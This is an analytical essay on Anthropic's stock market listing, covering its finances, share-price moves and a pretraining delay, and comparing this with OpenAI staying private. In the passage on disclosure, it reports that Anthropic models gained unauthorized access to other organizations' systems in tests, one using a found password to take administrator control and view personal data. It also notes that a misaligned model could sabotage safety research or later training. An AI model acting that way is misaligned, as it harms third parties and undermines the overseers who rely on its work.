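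Anthropic also told investors that worry about existential risk exists "within our organization". In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) called the prospectus's risk factors the wildest in the history of stock market listings. But Mowshowitz thought Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated most problems of controlling AI as ordinary engineering. Both views are reasonable, because the warnings are extreme for a prospectus but mild compared with what Anthropic's leaders say elsewhere.

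Anthropic has told its new owners that its plan to have AI do its research is dangerous and that the business needs it. Claude already does a growing share of that work, "including our safety research", as Nolan reported, and a misaligned model could undermine the research or tamper with the training of later models. Anthropic also admitted that its models' abilities may "advance more rapidly" than it can develop and test safety measures for them, yet its success depends on having the best models.

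The contracts Anthropic has signed for computing power add to the pressure. These figures come from Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion |
| Operating profit, leaving out share-based pay and some other items | $1.6 billion |
| Cash generated after investment | About $3.5 billion |
| Seven main contracts for computing | $630 billion |
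| Part of those contracts it can't cancel | About $441 billion |

Other counts of its commitments range from $750 billion to $900 billion, probably because they include different things. Anthropic expected to spend about $70 billion in the coming year, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). At its third-quarter sales level, it would bring in about $67 billion a year, so it has to grow to cover its spending.

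A delay reduces profit more when a company's costs are fixed. Suppose a company sells $100 billion a year, spends $70 billion on computing and $10 billion on everything else, and keeps $20 billion. If a delay cuts sales by 10%, profit drops to $17 billion if computing costs fall in proportion, but to $10 billion if they are fixed. Anthropic's customers can cut their use of Claude quickly, but some of Anthropic's own contracts require it to make minimum payments. Mills reported that missing certain obligations could trigger defaults on others and put the company's access to computing power at risk. A company close to default would also be nearly judgment-proof, meaning it could pay little in damages, which would weaken its selfish reasons to be careful.

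For now, though, investors have given Anthropic enough money to wait. It had $131 billion on hand before the listing and has since raised nearly $118 billion more. It could pay $70 billion a year for more than three years without selling anything. A delay of a few months would not threaten its survival, but a long one might, because its bills will rise as new data centers open.

### The listing and the first delay after it

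Anthropic sold shares at $83 each in its initial public offering, raising $81.3 billion (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026). Sales of extra shares brought the total to $93.5 billion, of which Anthropic received $91.6 billion. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price (Dina, *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*, 2026). The public sale transferred only about 6% of Anthropic to new owners, but the whole company now has a market price that changes throughout the trading day.

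| Date in November 2026 | Share price |
|---|---|
| 19, opening | $111.50 |
| 19, close | Just over $97 |
| 20, close | $88.91 |
| 24, early trading | $82.78 |
| Lowest point that week | $73.85 |
| 30, close | $106.45 |

Axios predicted in June that Anthropic's public benefit status could lead some investors to pay less for its shares. A discount would show that investors expect the mission to cost them money. If they expected Anthropic to give up 5% of its future profits for safety, for example, the company should be worth about 5% less, a difference of $75 billion at the listing price.

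No one could detect a difference of that size in these prices, which fell by a third and then rose by 44% within twelve days. Much of the fall had nothing to do with Anthropic, since the Nasdaq index lost 10% in the week of the listing, its worst week since early 2020. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*, put the company's value on November 24 at roughly 40 times its sales over the past year. That multiple gives little sign that the mission put buyers off, though they might have paid 45 times sales without it.

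Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI gives little evidence of whether investors discount a company for its mission. Anthropic's value at listing was about 22 times its annualized third-quarter sales, while OpenAI's target of $1.25 trillion is about 31 times the $40 billion in yearly sales that Fortune reported. But OpenAI was struggling to find investors at that price, and its sales may have grown since the report. OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, with a committee that can halt its releases, so its price may include a mission discount too. Investors may pay less for Anthropic because of its dispute with the Pentagon or because its founders can outvote them, or more because its mission attracts staff and customers.

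On November 30, eleven days after trading began, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay will last at least six weeks and could be longer if Anthropic is unhappy with its progress on safeguards. The shares rose 15.9% that day and closed above $100 for the first time.

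The stock probably rose for reasons other than the delay. Investors were expecting Anthropic to announce a discovery about encryption, and the index company MSCI was due to add the stock to its main indexes at that day's close, so funds that follow those indexes had to buy it. If the delay pushed all of Anthropic's future profits back by six weeks, it would lower the company's value by a little over 1%, or about $19 billion, at a discount rate of 10% a year. A loss of that size would be hard to notice in a day's gain of more than $250 billion. An analyst at the investment firm Wedbush expected no "material impacts" on revenue but thought that could change if the delay grew, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026). He wrote that investors already expected short delays from Anthropic.

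The delay shows that a listed AI company can announce one without its share price collapsing. It is also some evidence against Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. But Anthropic will do much less alone than it wants the law to require of everyone. AiSeek reports that Amodei asked Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using their newest models to develop the next ones, while Anthropic will try a wait of 14 days, about a fifth as long.

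Listing may also help the public by increasing disclosure, whatever shareholders' values are. The Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis told Ortutay that public companies reveal more, partly because investors ask more questions. The prospectus disclosed, for instance, that four of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator control and then viewed someone's personal information. Regulators and customers can use such facts too, though Anthropic has a reason to describe them in the least alarming way.

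### OpenAI's decision to stay private in 2026

By June 2026, OpenAI had filed confidentially for a stock market listing. On September 12, Altman told Fortune that the company would not go public that year. "Given everything happening with safety," he said, "right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public" (Barmann 2026, *OpenAI Won't Go Public This Year Amid Rising Fears About AI*). He added that there were risks OpenAI should not be able to take on humanity's behalf, and that it felt no pressure to list.

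Taken at face value, OpenAI's decision was a sacrifice for safety, giving up the chance to raise tens of billions of dollars so that it could make decisions without a share price to protect. Eight days later, it stopped all training of its most capable models for eleven days. As a private company, it could do that without risking a drop in its stock price the next day, though nobody knows whether a listed OpenAI would have acted differently.

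The timing also suited OpenAI commercially. Buyers might have demanded a low price because Jacob Coxon's warning had spread that week and the public had known since July that OpenAI's models had broken into another company. OpenAI would also have had to explain why Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had just joined its nonprofit board, thought neither the industry nor OpenAI was on track to make the risk acceptable. In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) argued that the September calls for a slowdown had more to do with business, since a race to spend billions on ever larger models may not be the best sales pitch.

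Anthropic faced the same public fears and listed two months later, although Barmann had expected it to postpone too. This makes it less likely that the fears alone kept OpenAI from selling shares, but Anthropic was growing fast and could probably count on more demand. In November Altman said that investors wanted far more AI shares than they could get (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Within two weeks the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had struggled to raise money privately and had cut its target from $30 billion to $20 billion.

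OpenAI now plans to list in 2027, so Altman may have postponed the listing by only a few months. While it stays private, OpenAI still has to persuade a few large investors to put in new money, and any of them can ask about its release schedule before signing. Anthropic's founders, by contrast, can ignore a shareholder who dislikes a delayed release, because that shareholder can only sell to someone else.
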